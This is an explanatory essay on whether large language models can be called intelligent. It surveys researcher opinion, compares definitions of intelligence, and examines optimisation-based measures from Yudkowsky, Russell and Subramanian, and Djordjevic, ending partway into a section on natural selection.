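# Can Large Language Models Be Called Intelligent? Optimisation, Breadth, World Models and the Category Dispute

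## What is being asked when people ask whether a language model is intelligent?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program with many adjustable numerical connections, that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They usually then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. The people who build and study these systems disagree about whether they are intelligent, partly because the word can mean different things. Psychologists and computer scientists have proposed dozens of definitions of intelligence in the past hundred years, and a language model easily meets some of them but has trouble meeting others.

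People can recognise clear cases of intelligence, and of its absence, without a definition. Language models are not a clear case, so it matters a good deal which definition one has in mind. Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023), in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, go a little too far in calling the question "is ChatGPT intelligent?" nonsensical until someone has fixed a definition and a way to test for it.

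### How developers build a language model and put it to use

The model receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common program splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and converts to three numbers. The network maps each token to a vector, a long list of numbers that can represent its possible meanings, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from the earlier text. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. After the last layer, the network gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again to get the next one.

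The network learns how to get from the input to those probabilities through training, rather than following rules that people wrote. In the first stage, pre-training, it predicts the next token in existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its connections (the "weights") to reduce the errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Earlier language systems had mostly learned one job each, such as translation, from examples that people had labelled by hand. Models that had only learned to predict the next token could handle a vast range of tasks, which Keller and Eisenmann describe as a surprise. This range is also the main reason people ask whether these systems in particular are intelligent.

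The next stage is post-training, in which developers train the model on examples of instructions and good responses. Human raters mark which outputs they prefer, and further training makes similar outputs more likely. For mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer, developers reward the model for correct results. They also train "reasoning" models to write out intermediate steps before replying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares models with and without reasoning on a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without reasoning answers "a sugar cube" and gives a made-up justification for every line. The reasoning model lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checks them against the clues and arrives at the coffee bean.

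The common description of an LLM as something that "only predicts the next token" is accurate about the form of its output and about pre-training. Post-training then raises the probability of the kinds of continuation that earned rewards, so the probabilities no longer estimate how a typical text would continue. This second stage is extensive. Anthropic writes in the technical documentation for its Claude Mythos 5 model that the model went through "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" to make it an assistant.

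A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that gives it tools, such as a memory, a web browser or control of a computer, and lets it plan, act, read the result and plan again. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had spent over a week on genomics research, largely on its own. It assembled data on millions of cells from 138 animal species, then designed and trained a separate machine learning model to find cells that play the same role in distantly related animals. That model outperformed a model 100 times larger that had recently appeared in *Science*.

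The question "Is it intelligent?" is ambiguous even if we agree on what "intelligent" means, because "it" may refer to the bare network, to a product like ChatGPT that combines several models with web access and an interface, or to an agent that works for days. A person can reasonably give a different answer for each.

### Intelligence, generality, understanding, consciousness

Someone who asks whether ChatGPT is intelligent may want to know any of four things.

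The question is whether the system has the ability that the word "intelligence" refers to, or enough of it. This ability may come in degrees and may be narrow. Sritriratanarak and Garcia think that chess engines and language models are both partly intelligent, each through its skill in its own domain. They also distinguish intelligence from properties that tend to accompany it in people. A simple control system has agency because it makes decisions to reach a goal, and it also has autonomy if it can carry out those decisions without approval, but neither property makes it intelligent.

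Whether a system is *generally* intelligent depends on the range of tasks it can do, and a chess program can do only one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "general-purpose" for systems that perform a variety of tasks, and it describes their abilities as "jagged", since the same system can pass a graduate-level science test and fail at something basic. How wide the range must be, and how many gaps it may have, can't be settled without a standard. OpenAI's charter sets one by defining artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." An essay in Notes from the Circus objects that a translator does not become less intelligent when machine translation drives down her rates. This seems right as an objection to *defining* intelligence by market value. It is a weaker objection to using the charter's wording as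 a rough measure of breadth, because paid work includes many kinds of task.

Understanding is harder to pin down, and the evidence tends to support two readings. Keller and Eisenmann give an example from a test psychologists use to see whether children can track other people's beliefs. In one version, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the child has to say what the character thinks is inside. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from the early ChatGPT period, could answer correctly. The psychologist Tomer Ullman then changed the story so that the bag was transparent and the character could see the popcorn. In many such variations, the model still attributed the false belief, and Ullman concluded in 2023 that it probably had no grasp of other minds. Two years later, Pi and colleagues spelled out in the text what follows from a bag being transparent, and many of the errors disappeared.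 Perhaps, then, the model could represent beliefs but knew too little about transparent bags. The two sides disagree about what the errors are evidence of, though they agree on which answers were wrong. Keller and Eisenmann think much of this disagreement comes from treating understanding as something a system has either at the human level or not at all.

Consciousness, finally, concerns whether the system has any experience. Researchers have begun to study this using separate measures. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) applied one assessment to the language models of 2024, humans, chickens and ELIZA, a chatbot program from the 1960s. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers and the public about experience in AI. Many people would say that a chicken has some experience but very little intelligence, and that a chess program has some intelligence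 but very little experience. If those views make sense together, whether a system is conscious is a separate question from whether it is intelligent.

Sritriratanarak and Garcia use the words differently. They call a system sentient if it has an internal model of the world that includes itself, so a robot that tracks its own position is already slightly sentient. Sentience in this sense is easy to test for, but the test doesn't answer someone who wants to know whether the robot feels anything.

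### What researchers mean by the word

The best evidence on how researchers use "intelligence" comes from a survey by Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*. Between November 2024 and January 2025 they collected 303 complete responses through mailing lists, social media and their own networks. The largest groups worked in natural language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and computational linguistics. About 240 respondents were in academia and 59 in industry, and most worked in north-western Europe or North America. Another 86 people started the questionnaire but didn't finish it, and many of them stopped just as the questions about intelligence began. Højer and colleagues take this as a sign that even people interested enough to volunteer find it hard to say what they mean by intelligence.

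Respondents ticked the criteria that mattered for their own use of the word, and then the ones they thought the language models of the time lacked. The table lists the ten criteria that the questionnaire gave a working definition for.

| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in LLM-based systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation (handling new types of data and situations) | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability (handling new environments and tasks) | 83% | 55% |
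| Reasoning (logical inference) | 83% | 59% |
| Acquiring knowledge and skills | 79% | 44% |
| Solving problems in a familiar domain | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
| Achieving goals | 55% | 32% |
| Interacting with an environment | 45% | 43% |
| Having a body | 23% | 53% |

In a survey by Højer and colleagues, generalisation, adaptability and reasoning were the top three criteria for intelligence across fields, occupations and career stages. More than half of the respondents found these criteria missing in language models, so unsurprisingly only 29% agreed that current systems were intelligent. About 40% expected that future systems with similar technology would be. When the survey asked which of several animals and machines were intelligent, chatbots built on language models ranked between ants and amoebas. Agents scored slightly lower than chatbots, which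 is odd because an agent is a chatbot's model with more abilities.

Senior and junior researchers in the survey chose much the same criteria for intelligence but reached different verdicts. About 56% of students and 48% of postdocs called the systems intelligent, while 77% of senior researchers disagreed. Researchers who counted creating intelligent technology among their goals were also more likely to say yes. Since the criteria were so similar, the disagreement must have another source. The groups may have interpreted "reasoning" differently, set different thresholds, or held different beliefs about what the models can do. The survey results cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations.

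Consciousness was part of what 35% of respondents meant by intelligence, so they do not separate the two. Only 36% listed understanding among the things language models lack. Højer and colleagues see this as a shift since 2022, when another survey found researchers evenly split on whether text-only models could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The 36% figure is weak evidence of a shift, though, because leaving a box unticked is a much smaller commitment than asserting that a model understands.

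The 29% is an imprecise measure of opinion because the respondents chose themselves and had to answer yes or no, although some complained that intelligence is a matter of degree. A bigger problem is that the survey closed in January 2025. That July, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Anthropic's week of genomics came a year later. The right-hand column of the table therefore records opinions about systems that newer ones have surpassed, although the column on what the word means is probably less outdated.

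### Four families of definition

Højer and colleagues drew most of their criteria from Legg and Hutter (2007). *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* contains some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, grouped by who wrote them. For language models, it is more useful to group the definitions by what a system would have to do or have to qualify as intelligent. Most of them then fall into four groups, with some overlap.

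**Performance on tests.** In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, published in the *New Republic* in 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote, "Intelligence is what the tests test." He had observed that when a large group of people takes two intelligence tests, their ranking stays roughly the same. Scores on separate parts of a test, such as arithmetic or verbal relations, agree less closely than scores on whole tests. Boring's explanation was that each part measures a special ability plus something common to all the parts, and that the special abilities cancel out in the total, leaving the common element, which is intelligence. He compared it to the power of an engine, which can do work only through a particular machine. He warned against mistaking this power for the whole mind, since some competent army surgeons scored low. He called his definition narrow and meant it as a starting point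 until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it.

**Achieving goals.** John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and said that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's definition adds limited resources, making intelligence "the ability to use optimally limited resources including time to achieve goals". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar idea, optimisation power, which measures how improbable it is that a random choice would do as well. Definitions of this sort dominate among AI researchers, but only 55% of respondents in the survey thought that achieving goals was relevant. Only 32% thought that language models were bad at it, so McCarthy's definition relies on one of the criteria on which the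 models already did comparatively well in early 2025.

Some definitions of intelligence centre on learning and adapting. The AI researcher Roger Schank wrote, "Intelligence means getting better over time." François Chollet's more recent and related definition, skill-acquisition efficiency, compares the skill a system gains with the knowledge and experience it needed. Under Schank's definition, the answer again depends on whether "it" refers to the training process or the finished model. The training process clearly qualifies, but the finished model is a doubtful case because its weights usually stay fixed while people use it, unless one counts what it picks up within a single conversation or task, or what its developers add in later rounds of training.

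**Inner capacities.** Lewis Terman, who developed the Stanford-Binet intelligence test, defined intelligence as "the ability to carry on abstract thinking." A statement signed by 52 experts describes it as a very general *mental* capability that includes reasoning, planning and comprehending complex ideas. Under definitions like these, a correct answer is only a sign of intelligence, because a system may have produced it without thinking. Some of these definitions also include the word "mental", so critics can object that applying them to a machine is a category mistake.

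Legg and Hutter think definitions of intelligence differ less than they seem to. They find three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combine these to define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The definition doesn't mention learning or understanding because they consider both implied, since an agent needs them to succeed in so many environments.

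Whether this move works depends on whether anything can succeed across a wide range of environments without understanding them, which is a question of fact. If nothing can, the definitions by goals and by inner capacities pick out the same systems, and we can choose between them for convenience. Otherwise, Legg and Hutter must call some systems intelligent that those who follow Terman would not. Sritriratanarak and Garcia agree with Legg and Hutter about what evidence should count. They want a definition that can be tested from inputs and outputs alone, so that nobody can dismiss a machine merely because it doesn't think as humans do.

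### How to judge a definition

There are many definitions of intelligence, and we would like to choose among them on grounds other than taste. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) uses a method that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap developed for the equally contested word "probability". Carnap called the task explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with a sharper one that science can use. He thought we could ask only whether the replacement is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than its rivals, because the everyday concept was never exact enough to settle whether a replacement is correct. He gave four tests for judging this.

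*Similarity to ordinary use* means that the new concept should fit most of the cases people already used the old word for. Chen gives an example of a definition that fails this requirement, which is to define intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres. Carnap did allow some departure from ordinary use. The everyday word "fish" once included whales and seals, and zoologists had good reason to exclude them.

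*Exactness* rules out definitions whose terms are as unclear as the word being defined. "The ability to understand and learn well" does poorly on this criterion because "understand" is no clearer than "intelligence". Chen adds that a definition used to compare people and machines needs words that mean the same thing for both. "Memory" doesn't mean the same thing for both, since one can buy more of it for a computer.

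*Fruitfulness* is a concept's ability to support general laws, as temperature does in physics. This can really be judged only in hindsight, so Chen looks for early signs that researchers can feasibly test for the property and that subjects who do better on the test also do better outside it. *Simplicity* comes last and mostly helps to choose between concepts that are otherwise about equal.

Chen applies all four to the definition of intelligence as what IQ tests test, with mixed results. For human beings, the definition is exact, because a fixed procedure produces the score, and very fruitful, because scores correlate with achievement at school and elsewhere. It fits ordinary use poorly, since infants, people who cannot read, and cats and dogs get no score at all. Average scores have also risen by roughly 5 to 25 points per generation. Many scholars do not believe that intelligence rose that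 fast, which makes sense only if they mean something by "intelligence" besides the score. As for simplicity, the definition is short, but it relies on a weighted average of many subtests and on the assumption that the special abilities cancel out.

IQ tests are also less fruitful when the test-taker is a machine. Researchers have built programs specifically to solve IQ puzzles, and a high score from such a program is little evidence of any other ability. A language model's training data may have included similar questions, in which case the model could outscore a rival that is better at everything outside the test. The scale is another problem because, as Legg and Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), an IQ is by definition a position relative to some larger group, and machines may differ from one another by many orders of magnitude. The essay in Notes from the Circus makes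 a related point, taken from the psychologist Joel Michell, that a ranking does not show that there is an underlying quantity. The IQ scale has no zero, and nobody has given a meaning to "twice as intelligent".

Each repair to the definition that Chen considers improves it in one respect but weakens it in another. Separate IQ tests for AI systems would probably tell us more about AI, but "IQ" would then mean different things for people and machines, so the definition would no longer be exact. A defender could instead claim that scores only approximate a "pure" intelligence, which infants and dogs may also have. This is closer to how people ordinarily use the word "intelligence", but it makes the definition less fruitful because a score would no longer settle the matter. Chen concludes that the definition works well for research on people but cannot serve as a universal one.

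Boring would probably have agreed. In the same article he considered tests for animals, and noted that a maze measures a special ability along with whatever common factor there may be. He wrote that nobody should count it as a test of intelligence until observation has established the correlation. Psychologists had repeatedly observed that correlation in people. To justify treating tests of language models as intelligence tests, someone would have to give many different models many different tests, see whether the rankings agree, and then see whether they still agree once the models are doing real work.

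## What does it mean to define intelligence as constrained optimisation?

Definitions of intelligence by goals, such as McCarthy's and Kurzweil's, don't depend on any particular test, but they are vague about what counts as achieving a goal well. Defining intelligence as constrained optimisation is an attempt to make this exact. Solving a constrained optimisation problem means finding an outcome that ranks as high as possible on some criterion without exceeding certain limits, such as a deadline or a budget. On this approach, a system is intelligent to the extent that it is good at solving such problems. Its proponents agree on most of the definition, but they have struggled to work out how to take the limits into account.

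### From a goal to an optimisation problem

Suppose a salesperson has to tour ten cities and return to the first. The possible outcomes are the round trips. The starting point and direction don't affect the length of a trip, so there are (9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1) ÷ 2 = 181,440 different trips. The fitness criterion is distance, with shorter trips ranking higher. A search is any procedure for settling on one trip. The salesperson could pick some at random and keep the shortest, measure all of them, or start with any trip and improve it. For instance, if two legs of a route cross on the map, reversing the part of the route between them makes the trip shorter. The search is also limited, since the salesperson may have time to measure only 100 trips, or may have a map with some of the distances missing.

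Without limits, finding the shortest trip would hardly require intelligence, because measuring every trip is bound to find it. A computer can do that for ten cities in a moment. Twenty cities allow about 60 million billion trips, which would take some 1,900 years to measure at a million per second. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008), a reader made the general point that an exhaustive search is usually the best algorithm if one ignores time and the number of attempts.

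### Yudkowsky's measure

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) gives a way to put a number on how good an outcome is. One ranks all the possible outcomes, counts those at least as good as the one reached, and divides by the total. The result is the chance that a random pick would have done as well. Because these chances are often tiny, Yudkowsky turns the fraction upside down and takes the logarithm to base 2, which gives an answer in bits:

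optimisation power = log₂ (number of all outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one reached)

Each additional bit halves the size of the target, so twenty bits means hitting a target of about one in a million. In the example, a trip of median length scores 1 bit, because half of all trips are at least as good. A trip in the best 0.01%, roughly the best 18, scores about 13.3 bits. The single shortest trip scores log₂ 181,440, or about 17.5 bits.

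An outcome can score highly without being the best possible. Yudkowsky's example in *Optimization* is a Toyota Corolla. It is not optimal, because some possible cars are faster, safer and cheaper to run. But it is highly optimised, because almost every other way of arranging its atoms, or even just the parts of its air conditioner, would be worse.

Random search makes a useful baseline. One random trip averages about 1.4 bits, and the best of 100 random trips averages about 7.5. After that, each doubling adds only about one bit. Suppose the salesperson instead improves a trip by uncrossing its legs, measures 100 trips along the way, and ends up with one in the best 0.01%, which is about 13.3 bits. A random search of the same length would do that well about one time in a hundred, and it would need around 5,600 trips to average 13.3 bits. Uncrossing legs did better because it used a fact about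 the problem, that crossed legs waste distance.

Language models can also find good solutions without trying most of the possibilities. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models puzzles about rearranging towers of labelled blocks, and checked whether the plans worked and how efficient they were. Classical search programs reached their limits as the number of possibilities grew, whereas the models' plans stayed very close to the theoretical optimum. The same happened with an equivalent puzzle about paths through a network of points, which didn't mention blocks or towers that might provide hints. Bohnet and colleagues found evidence for two explanations. The models may carry out the steps of an algorithm in their written reasoning, and they may also represent the whole network as a kind of map that makes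 the route easy to find.

### What the number depends on

The number of bits is exact only once someone has fixed the set of possible outcomes. Suppose we count every list of ten city names as an outcome, including lists that repeat some cities and leave out others. There are ten billion such lists, and 20 of them describe the shortest trip (ten starting points, two directions). The same trip now scores 28.9 bits instead of 17.5, even though the search hasn't changed. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 restatement of Yudkowsky's idea, replaces the plain count with a default probability distribution, which describes what one would expect to happen if the system did nothing. This helps because outcomes that were never likely no longer inflate the score. But one reader objected in the discussion that finding the right default distribution may be the whole problem. For example, getting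 a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, but the measure can reflect this only if someone has already worked out how likely tacos are in each place.

Ranking also discards how much better one outcome is than another. If there are three outcomes, the second best gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by measuring each outcome's value relative to the worst one, but finds that adding a terrible outcome with no chance of occurring can make the score arbitrarily low.

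The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different problem in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008). In his example, one program has to output ten million identical bits, and another has to output ten million bits that make a nice song when played as an MP3 file. Only two outputs meet the first requirement, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. Far more outputs are nice songs, so success at the second scores less. Yet the second program is very hard to write, while anyone can write the first in a few lines.

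Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy because a person sees the short program immediately. A solver that guessed blindly, and learned only whether each guess was right or wrong, would find it harder than the song. Another reader answered that the first task would again be much easier if the solver got a graded score after each guess. I think the reader is right, but this isn't an objection to the measure, because the bits measure how small the target is, not how hard it is to find. That difficulty depends on the clues that lead to the target and on who is looking. Yudkowsky accepts that what impresses people is more complicated than optimisation power.

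The fitness criterion has to be chosen in advance too. If someone flips a coin 30 times and decides afterwards that the sequence was the goal, the coin scores 30 bits. Yudkowsky's safeguard is to attribute a goal to something only if doing so improves predictions. It is much easier to predict that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, will win than to predict its moves, so describing it as trying to win is useful. Attributing a goal to the coin doesn't help predict the next 30 flips.

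*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, divides intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering towards an outcome. Predictions can be graded against what actually happened, usually by taking the logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the actual outcome. Using the probability itself as the score would encourage exaggeration. A forecaster who thought rain 80% likely would expect to score 0.8 by claiming to be certain of rain, but only 0.68 by reporting the real estimate. Developers use the logarithmic score when they train language models to predict text, so the criterion for pre-training is clear.

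Steering has no such fixed criterion, because two equally skilled generals may want opposite things. After post-training, a language model could count as optimising for the rewards its developers gave it, or for the goal in a user's request. A reply can do well by one of these measures and badly by the other.

### Counting the cost

Optimisation power depends only on the result, so a clever method and an exhaustive search that end at the same trip get the same score. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky suggested dividing the bits by the resources used. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, later adopted the same formula. According to MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013), if two agents are equally able to get what they want but one needs far more resources, the other seems to be optimising more intelligently.

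That is plausible when the two agents reach the same result. When the results differ, division gives absurd answers, as the round trips show.

| Method | Trips measured | Bits | Bits per trip | Bits minus 0.05 per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random guess | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Best of 100 random trips | 100 | 7.5 | 0.075 | 2.5 |
| Uncrossing legs | 100 | 13.3 | 0.133 | 8.3 |
| Measuring every trip | 181,440 | 17.5 | 0.0001 | −9,055 |

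Measured in bits per trip, a single random guess is about ten times as intelligent as the method of uncrossing legs. The problem is that this measure divides a logarithm, bits, by a plain count of trips. Doubling the trips gives random search only about one extra bit, so its ratio is highest if it stops after one guess. Systems therefore tend to score lower as they go on to achieve more.

The economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky at the time that dividing by resources made little sense, and in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* Yudkowsky conceded that it was "very naive". In his example, one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion arithmetical operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. Division rates them equal, but he thought the second was probably much better designed. Random search supports his view, because going from 40 bits to 80 by guessing takes about a trillion times as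 many guesses, while the second mind used only twice as many operations as the first.

There are at least two other ways to account for resource use. One is to subtract a fixed penalty for each unit of resource, as in the last column of the table. This gives a sensible order at 0.05 bits per trip, but at 0.2 bits uncrossing legs scores −6.7 and the random guess ranks first again. The other is to set a limit and compare what systems achieve within it. A LessWrong comment, *Can you make sense of Shane Legg's objection, then?*, defends Yudkowsky's original measure along these lines. If someone is going to smash an AI in a year unless it produces something, and its exhaustive search would take longer than that, it will achieve nothing and its optimisation power will be zero. The time limit is then part of the environment, so there is no need to divide by the resources used.

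Researchers now use two forms of constrained optimisation for language models. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025) describes a model's reasoning before an answer as a trade-off between accuracy and computation. One can cap the computation, or let the model use more on a hard question as long as the gain in accuracy is large enough, with a weight setting how much gain each extra unit of computation requires. The two forms are mathematically related, since lowering the cap has much the same effect as raising the weight.

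Yudkowsky ended up close to the fixed limit. He wrote that his idea amounts to ranking systems by how well they do with the same resources, and that this ranking may be only partial. Measuring every trip gives a better result than uncrossing legs but uses far more resources, so there may be no answer to which method is more intelligent.

For language models, it also matters which resources one counts. A model can produce a good plan in seconds, but only because of the computation that went into its training. Yudkowsky noticed the same ambiguity with Deep Blue, whose programmers did the work of writing it once, while the machine had to search afresh in every game. Someone interested in how well the finished system works will count only the resources used for each answer, but judging the intelligence of the whole process that led to the answer means counting the training too.

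### Efficient, and across domains

*Measuring Optimization Power* ends by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Besides being efficient, an intelligent system must therefore work across domains, which excludes systems that are good at only one kind of problem, however many bits of optimisation power they have. For example, a method that shortens a route by uncrossing its legs can't choose a birthday present. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure.

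Yudkowsky wanted the definition to give credit for solutions from outside the domain. In a real conflict, taking the opponent's queen off the chessboard by hand may be a creative move, and defining intelligence as skill at chess would rule it out. He also wanted to avoid using humans as the standard for intelligence. He thought IQ tests were as unsuitable for machines as a "Fly-Q" test based on pigeons would have been for the Wright brothers' aeroplane.

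The word "cross-domain" leaves open which domains count, a question Ord also raised. It can't be all of them, because mathematical results known as no-free-lunch theorems imply that no method beats the others on average over every possible problem. MIRI suggests giving more weight to goals and environments that people care about, so that doing science matters more than painting abstract art, and success in our solar system matters more than success inside a black hole. How to average over many environments is a large, separate question, but any such weighting brings human interests back into the definition.

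Hanson's alternative was a *production function*. Economists use these to describe how much a factory produces with given amounts of labour, machinery and materials. For a thinking system, the output would be its performance on a task, and the inputs would include computing time, memory and data. The function would also include features of the system, such as its design. One could then ask how much the output rises when one input rises a little and the rest stay the same. For random search on the round trips, the function is roughly a constant plus the logarithm of the number of trips, so extra trips help less and less, which the ratio did not show. Hanson admitted that it is hard to combine different tasks and inputs into a few sensible quantities, and to decide which of them should be called "intelligence".

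Yudkowsky replied by asking whether this was really less naive, since measuring the effect of a small increase also means dividing output by input. This reply is weak because a production function describes the whole curve, not only its slope at one point.

Yudkowsky's other objections are better. Economists can add up labour and steel because both have market prices, but the inputs to thinking often have no common unit. If he writes an essay that draws on a thousand memories, it is hard to say how much resource he has used. The outputs are equally hard to measure, because two copies of an essay are worth about as much as one. An outside observer also can't tell good use of resources from bad without already knowing what the resources are worth. If a mind would give up two units of processing power for one unit of memory, memory may be twice as valuable, or the mind may be bad at using its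 processors. Yudkowsky wanted to recognise intelligence in a system whose goals and workings are unknown, and one can't write down a production function for a system like that.

Hanson's approach seems better for comparing systems that people build. AI developers know how much computation and data went into a model, and routinely plot its scores against both. Yudkowsky's definition covers more cases, but he says nobody can calculate optimisation power for most real problems, and thinks of it as an ideal that practical measures approximate. The definition therefore does well on Carnap's test of exactness for toy problems like the ten cities, but has yet to do well on his test of fruitfulness outside them.

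### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian had earlier put the constraint in a different place, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They objected to the ideal of perfect rationality, on which an agent always takes the action with the highest expected value given what it has observed. No real agent can do this outside trivial environments, because working out the best action takes time and the world changes in the meantime. AI researchers had often settled for programs that eventually find the action that would have been best when they started. A chess program of this sort chooses the right move, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

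If a second layer decides how long it is worth thinking, that decision also takes time and is often harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian proposed looking for the best program rather than the best action or sequence of thoughts, because designers control the program, and the thoughts and actions follow from it.

In their notation, an agent function f says what an agent does after every possible series of observations, and V is the average value of the results in a set of environments E. A perfectly rational agent has the function

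f_opt = the f that maximises V(f, E), out of all possible functions.

A bounded-optimal agent on a machine M has the program

l_opt = the l that maximises V(l, M, E), out of all programs that M can run.

The value V already includes any harm from being slow. A chess program that always finds the ideal move will lose on time in a tournament, so it gets a low V. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, though that number has about 20 million digits, so at least one must have the best average result against a given group of grandmasters. Some program therefore meets the standard of bounded optimality, but nobody knows which one, even for chess on a computer this small.

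A much smaller example from the paper shows that the best program can differ from the one that computes the best answer. An agent has three rules for choosing an action. The quick rule takes 2 seconds and its choices are worth 0.2 on average, the middle rule takes 5 seconds and averages 0.5, and the slow rule takes 7 seconds and averages 0.7. With a 6-second deadline, the bounded-optimal program runs the middle rule and gets 0.5. The slow rule finishes one second too late, so a program that relies on it gets nothing.

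The same happens if the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the first 10 seconds. The slow rule meets the deadline 30% of the time and averages 0.21, while the middle rule meets it half the time and averages 0.25. A perfectly rational agent would take the best action without needing any time to compute, but this machine cannot run such an agent.

When deadlines are uncertain, it can help to run several rules in turn and act on the best one that has finished. Russell and Subramanian tested this on a simulated mail-sorting machine, which had to read the postal code on each letter before the next one arrived. They gave it a choice of 40 neural networks, and the slower ones were more accurate. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network, without using extra computing power. The sequence also coped better with more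 irregular arrival times.

Defining intelligence as bounded optimality could make a thermostat intelligent but not a frontier language model. The thermostat's chip may well be running the best program it could run, whereas nobody supposes that a frontier language model is the best program for its data centre. Bounded optimality is therefore better as a target for designers than as a way to compare systems, unless the comparison is between programs on the same machine. It is also very strict, because a program slightly worse than the best one does not qualify. Russell and Subramanian define a looser version, in which a program qualifies if it would match the best one when given a machine faster by some constant factor.

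They claimed that AI could be usefully seen as the study of bounded optimality, but added that this claim might not hold up over time. A closely related idea, resource-rational analysis, has been successful in psychology. As *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes it, resource-rational analysis treats the limits of human thought as part of the problem people are solving, and judges a way of thinking by how well it balances good decisions against the effort of reaching them. On this view, a person who uses a rough rule of thumb may be reasoning as well as anyone with a human brain could. Researchers have recently started to apply the idea to training language models.

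### Structure that is useful

Yudkowsky, and Russell and Subramanian, judge a system by its results, regardless of what goes on inside it. Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, keeps the limits on resources but adds a condition about internal structure. He defines intelligence as the capacity of an adaptive system, under limited resources, to acquire, compress and use internal structure that helps it predict, control and cope with disturbances across a range of environments. He is concerned that crystals and hurricanes also build up order, but he thinks they lack order that helps them deal with the world.

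Djordjevic distinguishes two things that the phrase "efficient optimisation" combines. *Adaptive reach* is a system's average chance of success across a set of environments. *Acquisition efficiency* is the amount of useful structure the system gains while learning, divided by the energy it dissipates. Information in the system counts as useful only if it concerns future states of the world that matter for success and adds something to what the system has just observed.

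He illustrates this with three simple agents. In each round, an agent sees two bits. One bit determines which action is safe, and the other is irrelevant. The first agent learns to store only the bit that matters, the second memorises a table of all four combinations, and the third stores only the irrelevant bit. The first two agents always choose correctly in training, and the third is right half the time. The first two each hold one bit of useful information, but the second uses more energy to learn its table, which makes the first 50% more efficient. Djordjevic then tested the agents in 1,000 environments with varying amounts of irrelevant information. The first agent had an adaptive reach of 1.00, the second 0.54 and the third zero.

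Separating reach from efficiency helps in judging whether language models are intelligent. Definitions based on learning, such as Schank's, are hard to apply to a finished model whose weights stay fixed. Under Djordjevic's definition, such a model's current acquisition efficiency is zero, but its reach may still be very high.

The example gives less support to the condition about internal structure. The agent with the rule and the agent with the table had the same amount of useful information. They differed in the resources they used to learn and in their success in new environments, both of which can be measured without deciding which information inside the agents is useful. Another problem is that acquisition efficiency is a ratio, so it can favour a system that learns one easy thing and stops. Djordjevic, who runs a company that makes AI infrastructure tools, avoids ranking systems by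 this number alone and recommends reporting all three quantities together.

He also says that there is no general way yet to measure useful structure. Applying his formula requires specifying which states of the world matter for success. In the example this was a single bit, but it is much less clear what they would be for a language model that both works on genomics and helps with wedding speeches.

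## Does the optimisation definition count too many things as intelligent?

Djordjevic added a condition about internal structure to avoid counting crystals and hurricanes as intelligent. Yudkowsky's definition, efficient cross-domain optimisation, has no such condition, so it must exclude them another way. Critics have tested it, and definitions like it, on natural selection, water running downhill, thermostats, bottle caps and rich people, all of which seem to reach unlikely outcomes without much intelligence of their own.

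### Natural selection

Natural selection has produced eyes, wings and brains, which are tiny targets among all the ways of arranging matter. It also works across domains. A gene can become more or less common because of any of its effects, however indirect, so the same process shaped both beehives and beaver dams.

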